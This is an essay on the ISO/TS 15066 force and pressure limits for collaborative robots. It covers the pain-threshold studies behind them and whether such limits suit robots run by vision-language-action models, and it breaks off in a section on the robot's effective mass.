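# What force limits for collaborative robots teach about acceptable incidental harm from robots run by foundation models

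## Collaborative robots, contact limits and robots run by foundation models

Power and force limiting is a safety method that lets a moving robot touch a person as long as the force and pressure of the contact stay below set limits. These limits vary by body region and come largely from experiments in which volunteers reported when increasing pressure began to hurt. Engineers designed the method for factory robots that repeat a preplanned task. A newer kind of robot takes spoken or written instructions, views the room through cameras and generates its movements as it goes. It does this with a foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data that can serve many tasks. These robots will sometimes bump into people too, and somebody has to decide which bumps are acceptable. The factory limits are an obvious starting point because they already specify, in newtons, how hard a machine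 may touch a person at work.

### From fences to permitted contact

An ordinary industrial robot is a strong, fast, jointed arm that runs through a programmed movement whether or not anyone is standing in the way. Companies traditionally kept people out while it ran, usually with a fence. *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), explains that this often made it impossible to automate a job that needed a person partway through. The fence prevented companies from combining people's skill at imprecise work with robots' ability to do precise and tiring work.

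The industry developed collaborative robots, or cobots, to work near people without a safety fence. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) describe the typical design as light, round-edged and full of sensors. They attribute much of the appeal to small and medium-sized firms that make many products in small batches and could not afford a large dedicated robot line. They also cite studies in which people working with robots cut cycle times by up to half compared with people working alone.

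The 2016 document sets out four modes in which a person and a robot may share a workspace. In a safety-rated monitored stop, the robot halts and stays halted while the person is inside. In hand guiding, the operator leads the arm by a handle or a similar device. Speed and separation monitoring uses sensors to track the distance between the two, and the robot slows or stops early enough that it never reaches the person while moving. Power and force limiting gives up on that last condition. It is the only one of the four, as Zanella and colleagues point out, that accounts for physical contact between robot and person. (Hand guiding involves touching, of course, but the operator does it deliberately.)

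Suppose a worker reaches across the bench for a screw just as the robot's arm swings round. Under speed and separation monitoring, the arm has already slowed or stopped. Under power and force limiting, it may hit the worker's forearm, but at a speed engineers chose to keep the blow under the forearm's limit. If the forearm can recoil, the contact is transient, meaning a brief impact. If the arm pins the forearm against the bench, the contact is quasi-static, meaning slow or sustained, and stricter limits apply. Each region of the body has a limit for force, in newtons, and another for pressure, in newtons per square centimetre, because a sharp edge does more damage than a padded one at the same force.

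Control Design's *ISO/TS 15066:2016 takes a step closer to human-robot interaction* predicted that most of the first shared workspaces would be small marked-off areas, with familiar fencing or other safeguards around the rest of the robot.

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and one for its installation. It contained some guidance on collaborative operation but focused on traditional industrial robots, as the trade magazine Drives & Controls noted in 2016. That year ISO published the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, 33 pages long, with the contact limits in an annex and a note that the values would probably change in later editions. The revision of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The revised standard incorporated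 the specification and applied the term "collaborative" to the application instead of the robot.

Zanella and colleagues report that the 2016 biomechanical limits went into Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025 unchanged. The contents pages of the 2025 edition of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* label Annex M "informative", which in ISO's usage means that it gives guidance, not requirements. They label the annex on separation distances "normative". The main text also has clauses on power and force limiting and on checking an installation against the biomechanical limits.

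The 2025 edition covers only industrial workplaces where the people present are working adults and the public has little or no access. It excludes consumer products, service robots that the public can approach, healthcare, and the lifting or carrying of people. It also excludes the hazards of mobility when a robot arm is mounted on a moving base. A separate standard for robots that must balance to stay upright is still in draft. The 2016 specification also excluded non-industrial robots, but stated that its safety principles "can be useful to other areas of robotics". That remark is a starting point for applying the limits in a kitchen, though it refers only to the principles and not to the numerical limits.

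### Harm, risk and incidental contact

Safety standards differ on what counts as harm. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, defines it as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Machine builders mostly use a narrower definition from ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety, which covers only physical injury or damage to health (quoted in Warren Forensics' *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding*, 2022). A robot that damages a laptop by knocking it off a table has done harm under the first definition but not the second. ISO 10218-2 belongs to the ISO 12100 family.

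Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often people are exposed, how often something goes wrong while they are, and whether they can get out of the way. Tolerable risk is the level people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. The ISO/IEC guide treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms and defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. By this definition, a robot can be safe and still occasionally hurt someone. Under the guide, drafters should also review the tolerable level when better technology makes a lower risk affordable. A contact limit reduces risk by capping how severe the harm from a single touch can be.

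The same guide distinguishes workplaces from homes and public places, which is important for household robots. Employers can often reduce risks further than is possible at home or in public, because they can train people, impose procedures and require protective equipment. Standards for homes and public places have to account for children, older people and people with disabilities, some of whom will not recognise the hazard.

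Incidental harm is harm that a robot causes unintentionally in doing its task. The forearm on the workbench is the standard example. Two other kinds of contact should be distinguished from it.

One is contact that the task itself requires. A robot that lifts a patient out of bed has to press on the patient's body, perhaps for a minute at a time, and should be judged on how well it does so, much as a nurse would be. The 2025 standard excludes such work. The other is malicious use, where an owner orders a robot to strike someone or an intruder takes over its controls. A force limit might soften the blow, but the remedies for malice are mostly cybersecurity and criminal law. Designers do, however, have to allow for some careless use. A worker who reaches into a running machine to free a jammed part is misusing it, but ISO/IEC call such misuse reasonably foreseeable because it follows from readily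 predictable human behaviour.

An awkward case in between is a household robot that mistakes a hand for the cup beside it and closes its gripper. The harm is incidental because the intention that counts here is that of the people who built, own or instruct the robot, and none of them wanted it to squeeze a hand. This holds even though the network selected the grip, so in one sense the contact was no accident.

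### How a vision-language-action model moves a robot

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, use the running example of a robot told to find a cup, wash it and put it in a given place. The robot then works in a loop.

Cameras photograph the scene, while sensors in the joints measure how the arm is bent and how fast it is moving. An image encoder, a part of the network usually trained on huge collections of pictures, compresses each photograph into numbers that represent what is where. One widely used VLA, OpenVLA, combines two such encoders. One of them learned by matching pictures to text, and this sort of training connects the word "cup" to a patch of the image. The numbers for the image and the instruction then enter a shared model,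 which outputs an action. The action is typically a small displacement of the gripper and a command to open or close it, often for several moments ahead.

Motors can't use such an action directly, so a controller, a much simpler and faster program, translates it into motor commands. The controller repeatedly compares the requested movement with the joint sensors' readings and computes a command for each motor until the arm has moved. The cameras then take new pictures, and the network produces the next action. Because the network is slow, some systems let the arm carry out one batch of actions while the network computes the next. A target that was correct when the cameras took their pictures can therefore be out of date when the gripper arrives.

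The policy is the learned rule that picks the robot's next movement based on what the robot senses. Engineers can put a safety layer beneath it, made of hardware or software that caps speed, force or energy whatever the policy commands.

Nobody writes the arm's path at any point in this loop. With a conventional robot, an engineer records or programs the path, and the arm repeats it thousands of times. In a VLA, the path depends on the camera images and on the network's internal parameters, which were set by training on demonstrations, simulations and earlier attempts. If the cup is moved ten centimetres to the left, the path changes. If a child's hand is next to the cup, the path may change again, in a way that the developers can observe but did not specify. The outcome is also uncertain. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the gripper may close without securing the cup, and the cause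 could be a stale position estimate, a poor grasp or a late movement.

Current systems often add a second model to the VLA. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2*, the VLA produces motor control and a separate "embodied reasoning" model makes plans. The reasoning model breaks up long jobs, tracks its progress on video and can use tools such as Google Search, according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. A smaller VLA runs on the robot's own hardware. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes it as suited to a wide range of tasks and several types of robot. As of July, this smaller model was available only to trusted testers.

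### Where such robots work at the end of 2026

Robots run by foundation models mostly do not work in homes yet. In *What "Safe Robot" Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) say that around 5 million industrial robots are in use and that most deployed robots are still the older, single-purpose kind that paint cars or assemble circuit boards. They call the more versatile AI robots "glitchy".

Market researchers publish figures for humanoids, which are not the same category as robots run by foundation models, since a VLA can also run a plain tabletop arm and some humanoids only perform fixed dance routines without one. Still, the humanoid figures give an idea of where general-purpose machines are going. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of the year. Over 60% went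 to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, about 19% to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. So fewer than one in five went to the sort of workplace for which ISO wrote its contact limits.

These counts are rough. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports Counterpoint's figure alongside another research firm's figure of 19,100 and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000. The upward trend is clearer than the exact totals. Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 robots shipped in the third quarter, bringing the year's total above 38,000, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Most of the growth came from parks, shops and other public venues, which are full of people who are not employees, many of them children.

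Evidence about VLAs in particular consists of individual cases. Counterpoint Research report that the Chinese company Galbot has built VLAs for industrial use and, in March, announced successful tests on production lines of the battery maker CATL. The trade site HumanoidMegaHub reported in early December that Amazon was running a 62-billion-parameter robot model on 500 machines. The American company Figure tested its humanoids in 30 unfamiliar homes, on jobs such as folding towels and making beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots finished the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. Jie Tan, a robotics director at Google DeepMind quoted by Rachman and colleagues, now expects robots in daily life within five to ten years.

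### The argument for carrying the limits over

The argument for applying the factory limits to these robots starts from the fact that industry already accepts that a machine may touch a worker below a stated load. The same blow has the same effect on a forearm whether a programmer or a neural network set the robot's path. The argument concludes that regulators should hold VLA-run robots to the same sort of limit and treat contact below it as acceptable incidental harm. In full, it needs seven premises.

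1. Pain onset, the load at which a person first reports that pressure has become painful, marks the boundary of tolerable contact.
2. Engineers can convert a limit on the body into a limit on the robot.
3. Engineers can foresee the contacts that a robot will make and test them before use.
4. If each contact is tolerable, so is the total.
5. The people whom the robot touches resemble the people whom researchers tested, and have accepted the contact.
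6. The robot will keep to the limit.
7. Force captures the harm that matters.

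## Pain onset as the boundary of tolerable contact

The first premise is that contact is tolerable up to the load at which pressure starts to hurt. That load varies widely between people, so setting a standard requires testing many of them and then choosing a number. The main measurements come from the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed a small plunger into 100 volunteers at 29 points on the body until it hurt.

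### How the Mainz researchers measured pain

Germany's statutory accident insurers commissioned the study as project FP 317. Their umbrella body, the DGUV, had already issued contact limits for collaborative robots, but according to its *Pain threshold map*, those were only guideline values drawn from the literature and scattered laboratory tests.

Each volunteer sat or stood in a test rig while staff immobilised the body part with vacuum cushions. Staff aimed the plunger of a machine called an algometer at one of the 29 points, and the machine drove it into the skin with a force that rose by 2 to 5 newtons a second. The plunger had a square face 14 millimetres across, with well-rounded edges. The volunteer pressed a button as soon as the pressure first became painful. The machine recorded the force and depth, and a pressure-sensitive film on the plunger recorded where the load concentrated.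 The researchers tested every point three times, in random order.

Ordinary algometers give only the total force or the average pressure. In *Pressure pain thresholds*, Geissler, Letzel and colleagues explain that they added the film because they suspected that small peaks of pressure set off the pain. They found sharp, irregular peaks over bone, while in soft muscle the pressure built up around the plunger's corners. The pressure limits that ISO later took from Mainz apply to peak pressure, so they can't be compared with an average over the contact area.

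The volunteers were healthy adults aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metalworkers. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* reports a median threshold of 15 newtons at the jaw muscle, roughly the weight of a 1.5-kilogram bag resting on the plunger. A tenth of the thresholds there were below 9 newtons and a tenth were above 26. At the pad of the forefinger, the median was 58 newtons, with a range from 35 to 102 between the same percentiles. Peak pressures varied even more, from 34 to 182 N/cm² at the jaw (median 66) and from 84 to 341 N/cm² at the fingertip (median 185). Most of this variation came from differences between the volunteers. Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds, while age made little difference.

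Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014) reported the findings to the insurers in *Kollaborierende Roboter*, in time for ISO's 2016 specification.

### From a spread of thresholds to a single limit

ISO's committee needed one number for each body point. As Behrens and Pliske (2019) explain in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, it took the third quartile, the value below which three quarters of the recorded thresholds fall. (Roland Behrens works on robot safety at Fraunhofer IFF, a research institute in Magdeburg, and Gerald Pliske is a trauma surgeon at the university there.)

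A person's pain threshold is the load at which they start to hurt. If three quarters of the thresholds lie below the limit, then about three in four people are already in pain when the robot reaches it. The standard therefore sets the onset of pain at the level for someone with a fairly high threshold.

The Mainz percentiles support this. If the thresholds follow a lognormal distribution, which Behrens and Pliske found the best fit for their own readings, the Mainz medians and 90th percentiles imply third quartiles of about 113 N/cm² at the jaw and 255 at the fingertip. These are close to ISO's limits of 110 and 270. A limit meant to spare nine people in ten from pain would have to use the 10th percentile, which is 34 N/cm² at the jaw and 84 at the fingertip.

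Only the pressure limits in ISO's table come from Mainz. According to Behrens and Elkmann (2019), in *From Head to Toe*, the pressure values for slow contact are based on tests with volunteers, while the force values are based on unverified figures from the literature. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes how the insurers' institute searched publications and databases for injury data to set its first reference limits. So ISO's pressure limits are based on reports of pain, but its force limits go back largely to records of injury.

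(DGUV's page on the pain map credits the Mainz project with the force limits as well. The numbers make that unlikely. Nine tenths of the Mainz thresholds at the jaw were below 26 newtons, and ISO's force limit there is 65.)

Behrens and Pliske describe most of the force limits ISO published in 2016 as provisional, because no complete, verified set existed at the time. The committee knew the values were poorly supported, but the 2025 edition kept them.

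Behrens and Pliske give the rule that connects the force limit with the pressure limit. For a contact area *A*, the permitted force is

F(A) = p × A, up to a ceiling of F_max,

where *p* is the pressure limit and F_max the force limit. On the forearm muscle, where ISO allows 180 N/cm² and 160 newtons, the two meet at about 0.9 square centimetres. If the contact is smaller than that, roughly a little fingernail, pressure is the tighter constraint. The physiology behind the rule is that signals from pain-sensing nerve endings converge in the spinal cord, which passes them on only when their sum is large enough. A few strong signals from a corner can reach that sum, and so can many weak ones from a broad pad. Behrens and Elkmann show two blows from a study of arm and hand injuries that illustrate the difference. One reached 928 newtons with a peak pressure of only 80 N/cm², and the volunteer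 rated the pain at 3. The other reached just 292 newtons but 366 N/cm², and scored 4.

*Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) lists ISO's limits for all 29 points, and its pressure values match those in Behrens and Elkmann's slides. The table below gives seven of the points. All values are for slow contact. For brief impacts, ISO doubles most of them, but not those for the head. The last column comes from Behrens and Pliske's tests with a broad, soft probe, which produces the kind of contact a force limit is supposed to cover.

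| Body point | ISO pressure limit (N/cm²), from Mainz | ISO force limit (N), from older literature | Third quartile of pain onset, soft probe (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of forehead | 130 | 130 | 103 |
| Jaw muscle | 110 | 65 | 51 |
| Shoulder joint | 160 | 210 | 69 |
| Abdominal muscle | 140 | 110 | 63 |
| Forearm muscle | 180 | 160 | 104 |
| Forefinger pad, non-dominant hand | 270 | 140 | 159 |
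| Middle of shin | 220 | 130 | 146 |

### The Fraunhofer experiments

Those tests were part of three studies that Fraunhofer IFF ran between 2015 and 2019 to replace the provisional values. The team tested 112 people at 28 of ISO's 29 points and collected about 29,000 readings. For slow contact, they used the same type of algometer as Mainz. For impacts, they built a weighted pendulum that struck at up to 1.25 metres a second and released it from increasing heights until the volunteer said "stop". Volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds through headphones so that they wouldn't tense up before the impact.

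At 18 of the 28 points tested with the soft probe, the ISO force limit is higher than the third quartile that Behrens and Pliske measured, so it is too high by the committee's own rule. The other ten points are all on the hand or the lower leg, where ISO was stricter than the rule required. At the shoulder joint, the chest muscle and the lowest neck vertebra, every reading of pain onset was below the ISO force limit. The highest reading at the shoulder was 168 newtons, against a limit of 210.

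The pressure limits were no more reliable, which is more surprising because they were supposed to be the verified part. A control group of 11 people repeated the Mainz procedure with the same plunger. Their pain-onset forces were close to those from Mainz, but their peak pressures were far lower. The third quartile was about 30 N/cm² on the jaw muscle and 40 on the abdomen, compared with ISO limits of 110 and 140. On the back of the hand, the two nearly agreed. At half of the 28 points, every reading from the control group was below ISO's pressure limit. Behrens and Pliske write that they do not believe the Mainz values represent actual pain thresholds, and they recommend lower ones.

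Eleven people are too few to settle the exact values. But if the Magdeburg volunteers had been more sensitive, their forces should have been lower too, and only the pressures differ. The more likely cause is how the two teams measured or processed the pressure under the plunger. The Mainz jaw figures look odd because a force of 15 newtons spread evenly over the plunger's face gives about 8 N/cm², while the median peak was 66 N/cm², on soft muscle. Higher pressure at the plunger's corners may explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it.

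The Fraunhofer team also found that women had lower thresholds than men at many points on the trunk, arms and legs, but not reliably at the forehead, temple, jaw or forefinger. The gap was largest at places like the breastbone, where the third-quartile threshold was roughly 51 newtons for women and 97 for men, based on curves the team later fitted to the soft-probe readings. ISO's limit there is 140 newtons. Only 13 women took part in that test, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The limits the team later proposed assume a workforce that is 70% male, and would be lower for a household.

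Occupation mattered less than the Mainz results had suggested. Behrens and Pliske found no significant difference between industrial workers and other volunteers.

### How far pain onset is from unbearable pain

The Mainz and Fraunhofer volunteers stopped at the first hint of pain. Han and colleagues, at Kyung Hee University in South Korea, asked 40 healthy men in their twenties to keep going. An experimenter turned a handwheel to press a probe into each of the 29 points. The volunteer signalled once when the pressure became painful and again when he could not bear any more. The team first trained the men with a standard scale of cartoon faces in increasing distress, to make their signals comparable.

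Pain became unbearable at much higher forces than those at which it began. With a soft cylindrical probe, the third quartile for unbearable pain ranged from 2.4 times the one for pain onset, at the kneecap, to 6.1 times, at the forearm bone. On the forehead, the third quartile was 111 newtons for pain onset and 413 for unbearable pain. Most of ISO's limits were above the third quartile for pain onset and below the one for unbearable pain. The jaw limit is worrying because ISO allows 110 N/cm², and three quarters of the men had reached the most pressure they could stand there by 118 N/cm².

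The men came through this surprisingly well. The team photographed the skin at least a day later and found mainly faint redness, with a few small bruises. Most of the men still felt tenderness at the lowest neck vertebra and the breastbone when someone pressed there, but a specialist judged that nobody needed treatment. (The paper isn't quite consistent about this. Its text rules out any reaction of grade 3 or worse on a scale that runs to 5, while the caption to its sample photographs labels two of them grade 3, meaning violet bruising.)

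Han and colleagues conclude that standards could use maximum bearable pain as the limit, so that robots can work faster at little extra risk. This has some support if the risk in question is injury to fit young men. But the limit is hard to defend as a measure of what people should tolerate from a machine, because Han and colleagues define maximum bearable pain as the level at which a person would avoid the robot afterwards, and a worker who avoids the robot has shown that the contact was not tolerable.

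*Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024) reports a smaller trial on impacts, which Kyung Hee University ran with Fraunhofer IFF. A pendulum of about 13 kilograms struck 37 men on the upper arm and the thigh, at speeds that rose from 0.8 to at most 2 metres a second. The researchers used an aluminium wedge and a broader aluminium cylinder, and left the arm or leg free to move, as it would be in most real collisions. The wedge caused pain at lower forces than the cylinder. The resulting limits were lower than ISO's but higher than those from Fraunhofer's earlier tests, in which volunteers were strapped in place. The upper arm tolerated more force than the thigh in this trial, whereas the thigh clearly tolerated more in the earlier tests. A difference in posture or probe seems able to reverse the ranking, which is a reason to distrust any single number for "the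 arm".

In the 148 series of blows, the researchers saw reddened skin twice and no bruises. However, they photographed the skin immediately after the collision, and a bruise can take longer to appear.

### Hurting volunteers to set a limit

All these numbers come from tests on people who agreed to be hurt. Some researchers have tried to avoid this by hitting pig tissue, which is mechanically similar to human tissue, but Han and colleagues point out that such tests can't show what the blow feels like. Behrens and Elkmann searched more than 800 sources for data on impacts and found only a few usable studies on volunteers.

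In return, an ethics committee asked for the safeguards in the Magdeburg procedure. Volunteers attended a briefing and had a week to decide. Doctors screened them, and an insurer covered them against injury but never had to pay a claim. In the slow tests, the force increased only while the volunteer kept a switch pressed, and pushing the switch further made the plunger spring back at once. The doctors also set the order of testing. The team began with the arms and legs, which withstand more, and moved on to the head and the rest of the trunk only after confirming that pain came well before serious injury.

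Causing this pain seems acceptable because it was slight, the volunteers could stop it at will, and without such tests the first people to learn how hard a robot can press before it hurts would be workers with no switch to stop it. But the ethical rules limited the tests to healthy adults, which excluded children, and DGUV warns that the results do not readily transfer to people who are ill.

The rules also left the Magdeburg study without measurements for the neck muscle, although the neck is one of the places where a robot could do most damage. The doctors refused to allow any tests there because nerves that control vital functions run close by and a volunteer might lose consciousness and fall. The Mainz team had pressed slowly on that muscle, and ISO lists limits for it. Behrens and Pliske propose replacing those limits with an estimate, which they made by adding a tenth to the jaw muscle's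 limit.

Fraunhofer IFF did get approval to go past pain onset on the arm and hand. In a pilot study with 21 people, it repeated the blows more than a week apart, harder each time, until a bruise or swelling appeared. The robot maker KUKA and the carmaker Daimler supported that study, while the insurers paid for the work on pain. Both companies stand to gain from limits that let robots move faster, which helps explain why they would want a limit based on injury but doesn't discredit the results.

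### Does pain onset mark the right boundary?

Pain onset is a practical limit because it is about the highest load researchers can apply to volunteers across almost the whole body without expecting to injure them. It should also leave a margin, since pain usually comes before damage. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019), a study of 90 Korean men tested at 15 points on the body, rests on that assumption. The people affected can also understand the limit, since a worker who has no idea what 160 newtons feels like still knows what "it may press until it just begins to hurt" means. Han and colleagues define pain onset concretely as pain after which a person would still go back to using the robot as it is.

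Critics can object that pain is too subjective to build a standard on. DGUV itself describes the pain threshold as a judgement made in the brain that varies between people and within the same person over time. Forehead readings in Behrens and Pliske's tests ranged from under 3 newtons to 294. Physiotherapy researchers have also found that the measured threshold changes with the wording used to tell people when to stop the test.

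A standard can base a limit on pain onset even though people's thresholds differ, as long as the distribution of thresholds is reasonably stable. Both DGUV's analysis and work on repeated testing attribute most of the variation to lasting differences between people. With a stable distribution, a committee can choose what share of people would feel pain at the limit. The more serious problem is that ISO's committee chose three in four, while most readers will take the limit as a promise of no pain.

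A more serious objection is that pain doesn't always come before injury. In the Mainz study, where everyone stopped at the first feeling of pain, the researchers still counted 16 small bruises. That is about one in 750 measurements, but the bruises occurred in 10 of the 100 volunteers. They appeared only from the second round of testing onwards, so repetition may have played a part. Behrens and Elkmann add that looking at the skin misses injuries that an MRI scan reveals. They also state in their slides that pain thresholds exceed injury thresholds, the reverse of the usual assumption. This may be a mistake, because the Fraunhofer group later put the onset of bruising at about three times the load at which pain begins. Or the scans may have picked up damage at loads that didn't hurt.

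Defenders reply that the bruises were minimal and that the Fraunhofer pain tests caused no visible injury. The 2024 impact trial likewise justifies the third quartile by how few mild injuries occurred. But each volunteer stopped at their own threshold, so the sensitive ones never felt the load that the third quartile would permit. Someone whose jaw starts to hurt at 34 N/cm² could receive 110 N/cm² under ISO's limit, more than three times as much. If sensitive people also bruise more easily, which nobody seems to have tested, the limit could leave them no margin before injury.

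Han and colleagues provide the better evidence, because they took every volunteer far past his own pain onset and still saw little damage. Their result makes it fairly likely that ISO's limits prevent serious injury from slow contact in healthy young men. It is much weaker evidence that the limits protect older women with thin skin.

A limit on pain differs from a limit on harm. Engineers tend to raise this distinction because they find the pain limit too strict. If harm means injury, as it does in the machine-safety standards, then a contact that only hurts is harmless and the robot is slow for no good reason. DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) classes such contacts as unpleasant events rather than injuries. Fraunhofer IFF's *Robots* reports that insurers, users and manufacturers agreed on a looser boundary for human error and technical faults, which allows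 a slight swelling or bruise but not damage to the skin's surface.

The limit can also seem too lax. Smeets (2022), in *Personal influencing factors for pressure*, quotes the standard medical definition of pain as an unpleasant experience that resembles the one associated with tissue damage, whether or not any damage occurs. On that view, pain is bad in itself, so a robot that causes it does some harm even if it damages no tissue.

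The reply to both is that pain onset serves as a proxy for injury. It is useful wherever pain reliably comes before injury, and limiting pain is worthwhile anyway because people mind it. The evidence supports using this proxy on the limbs and most of the trunk of a healthy adult. The Magdeburg doctors did not trust pain to give enough warning at the neck, although they let volunteers stop at the first twinge everywhere else.

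The premise is defensible in principle for most of an adult's body, but ISO's numbers don't implement it. A regulator who wanted to keep household robots below pain onset for nine people in ten could start from the Mainz 10th percentiles, which are less than a third of ISO's pressure limits at both the jaw and the fingertip. If the Fraunhofer control group's pressure measurements are right, the jaw limit would have to be even lower.

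## From a limit on the body to a limit on the robot's speed

The second premise is that a limit on the body converts into a limit on the robot. In practice, this mostly means converting a force limit into a speed limit, because an engineer can set the robot's speed in advance but not the force of a collision, which depends on what the robot hits and how. ISO's method uses a model simple enough for a school physics lesson. The model needs only four numbers, and most of the difficulty is knowing their values at the moment of contact.

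### Knocks, clamps and the case in between

ISO's 2016 specification calls contact quasi-static if the robot can trap the body part and transient if the body part can recoil. One accident can include both. If a robot arm comes down on a hand resting on a bench, the force spikes and then settles to the steady push of the motors. Engineers usually compare the force in the first half-second with the transient limit and the force after that with the quasi-static limit. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) gives a transient limit of 280 newtons and a quasi-static limit of 140 newtons for the back of the hand.

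Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, object that the specification mixes up whether the body part can move away with how long the force lasts. Many cobots now pull back when they sense a collision. Suppose one of them strikes the hand on the bench and retreats within a tenth of a second. The hand can't move away, so the contact is quasi-static by the definition above. But the contact is also brief, and a later passage of the specification makes duration part of the definition. A guide from the testing company TÜV Austria treats a contact as transient if it lasts at most half a second and the person can then withdraw. Two competent engineers can therefore apply limits that differ by a factor of two to the same blow. Below, "clamped contact" means any contact, however long, in which the body part can't recoil.

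### Why brief impacts get twice the limit

People tolerate a higher force when it lasts only a moment. ISO's committee had slow-contact limits for the whole body but no similar set for impacts, so it doubled the slow-contact limits, except on the skull, forehead and face. Zanella and colleagues cite two studies, from 1995 and 2003, to support the factor of two, though DGUV calls such factors estimates.

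Behrens and Pliske used pendulum tests at Fraunhofer IFF to check ISO's doubling of the limit for brief impacts. At all 28 points, a brief impact started to hurt at a higher force than a slow squeeze, so the principle of a higher limit for impacts is sound. But the ratio of the two forces ranged from 1.1 at the temple to 2.8 at the end joint of the forefinger. Of the 25 points where ISO doubles the limit, 14 had a ratio below two. Most of the points at or above two were on the hand. At the breastbone, pain began at 90 newtons for slow contact and 110 for an impact, whereas ISO's limits are 140 and 280.

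The impact tests also add to the doubts about the Mainz pressure measurements. If the Mainz figures are right, then at 18 of the 28 points a brief knock starts to hurt at a lower pressure than a slow squeeze, which would reverse the pattern in the forces. With the pressures from Fraunhofer's own control group, the impact limit is higher than the squeeze limit everywhere.

DGUV has passed the Fraunhofer results to the standards committees. A new ISO document on biomechanical thresholds has been in preparation since June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, a project page from the German standards body DIN.

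### Two masses and a spring

ISO models the collision as two blocks on a line. One has the robot's effective mass, *m_R*, and moves at speed *v*. The other has the effective mass of the body part, *m_H*, and is at rest. A spring of stiffness *k* between them represents the soft tissue.

When the robot arrives, the spring shortens, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up. At some instant the two blocks have the same speed. The spring is then at its shortest, and the force is at its peak. Conservation of momentum gives the shared speed:

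v* = m_R·v / (m_R + m_H)

The kinetic energy before contact was ½·m_R·v², and at the peak it is ½·(m_R + m_H)·v*². Subtracting the second from the first gives the energy that has gone into the spring:

½·μ·v², where μ = m_R·m_H / (m_R + m_H)

Physicists call μ the reduced mass. It is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. A spring pressed with force *F* stores the energy

U = F² / 2k

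Setting the two energies equal, with *F* at the limit for that part of the body, gives the highest permitted speed:

v_max = F_max / √(k·μ)

(Zanella and colleagues also print this in terms of energy, but their version has lost a factor of two and put the energy outside the square root. It should read v_max = √(2U/μ).)

The permitted speed is proportional to the force limit and inversely proportional to the square roots of stiffness and mass. If the person is also moving, *v* is the speed at which the two approach each other, so a robot that keeps to its speed limit can still exceed the force limit when somebody walks into it.

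Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, call the formula severely conservative, partly because ISO assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the two bodies end up moving together. Zanella and colleagues reply that the derivation doesn't need this assumption. The force peaks when the two masses share a speed, so whether they then stick together or bounce apart doesn't affect the peak. They seem to be right. The formula is instead cautious because it puts all the lost energy into the spring, while a real collision also loses some to friction and padding. Svarny and colleagues found that a soft cover on the robot cut the force of free impacts by about 40%.

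### A robot arm and a chest

For the chest, ISO's body model gives a force limit of 140 newtons for slow contact, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces these values. For a brief impact, the force limit doubles to 280 newtons. At that force, the modelled chest compresses by 11 millimetres and stores 1.57 joules, about the energy of a 160-gram apple that has fallen one metre.

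For a robot with an effective mass of 15 kilograms, the reduced mass is 15 × 40 / 55, or 10.9 kilograms. With the stiffness written as 25,000 newtons per metre, the permitted speed is 280 / √(25,000 × 10.9), or about 0.54 metres per second. For a robot of 30 kilograms, the reduced mass is 17.1 kilograms and the permitted speed is 0.43 metres per second. Doubling the robot's mass lowers the permitted speed by only about a fifth, because the person's body moves when the robot hits it.

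A person standing against a wall can't give way. The model represents this by making *m_H* infinite, so the reduced mass equals the robot's mass. Someone then has to decide which force limit applies.

| Situation of the chest | Force limit (N) | Speed of a 15 kg robot (m/s) | Speed of a 30 kg robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to recoil | 280 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Against a wall, robot retreats at once | 280 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
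| Against a wall, robot keeps pressing | 140 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The choice of force limit affects the robot's allowable speed at least as much as whether a wall stops the person from recoiling. If an impact on the breastbone starts to hurt at 110 newtons, as it did in the Fraunhofer tests, the 15-kilogram robot should slow from 0.54 to 0.21 metres per second even when the person is free to recoil.

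### How heavy is a robot?

ISO's specification offers a rough rule for the robot's effective mass:

m_R = M/2 + m_L

Here *M* is the total mass of the moving parts and *m_L* is the payload, including the tool. The moving parts of a UR10e, a common cobot, weigh about 30 kilograms, so its effective mass with no payload is about 15 kilograms.

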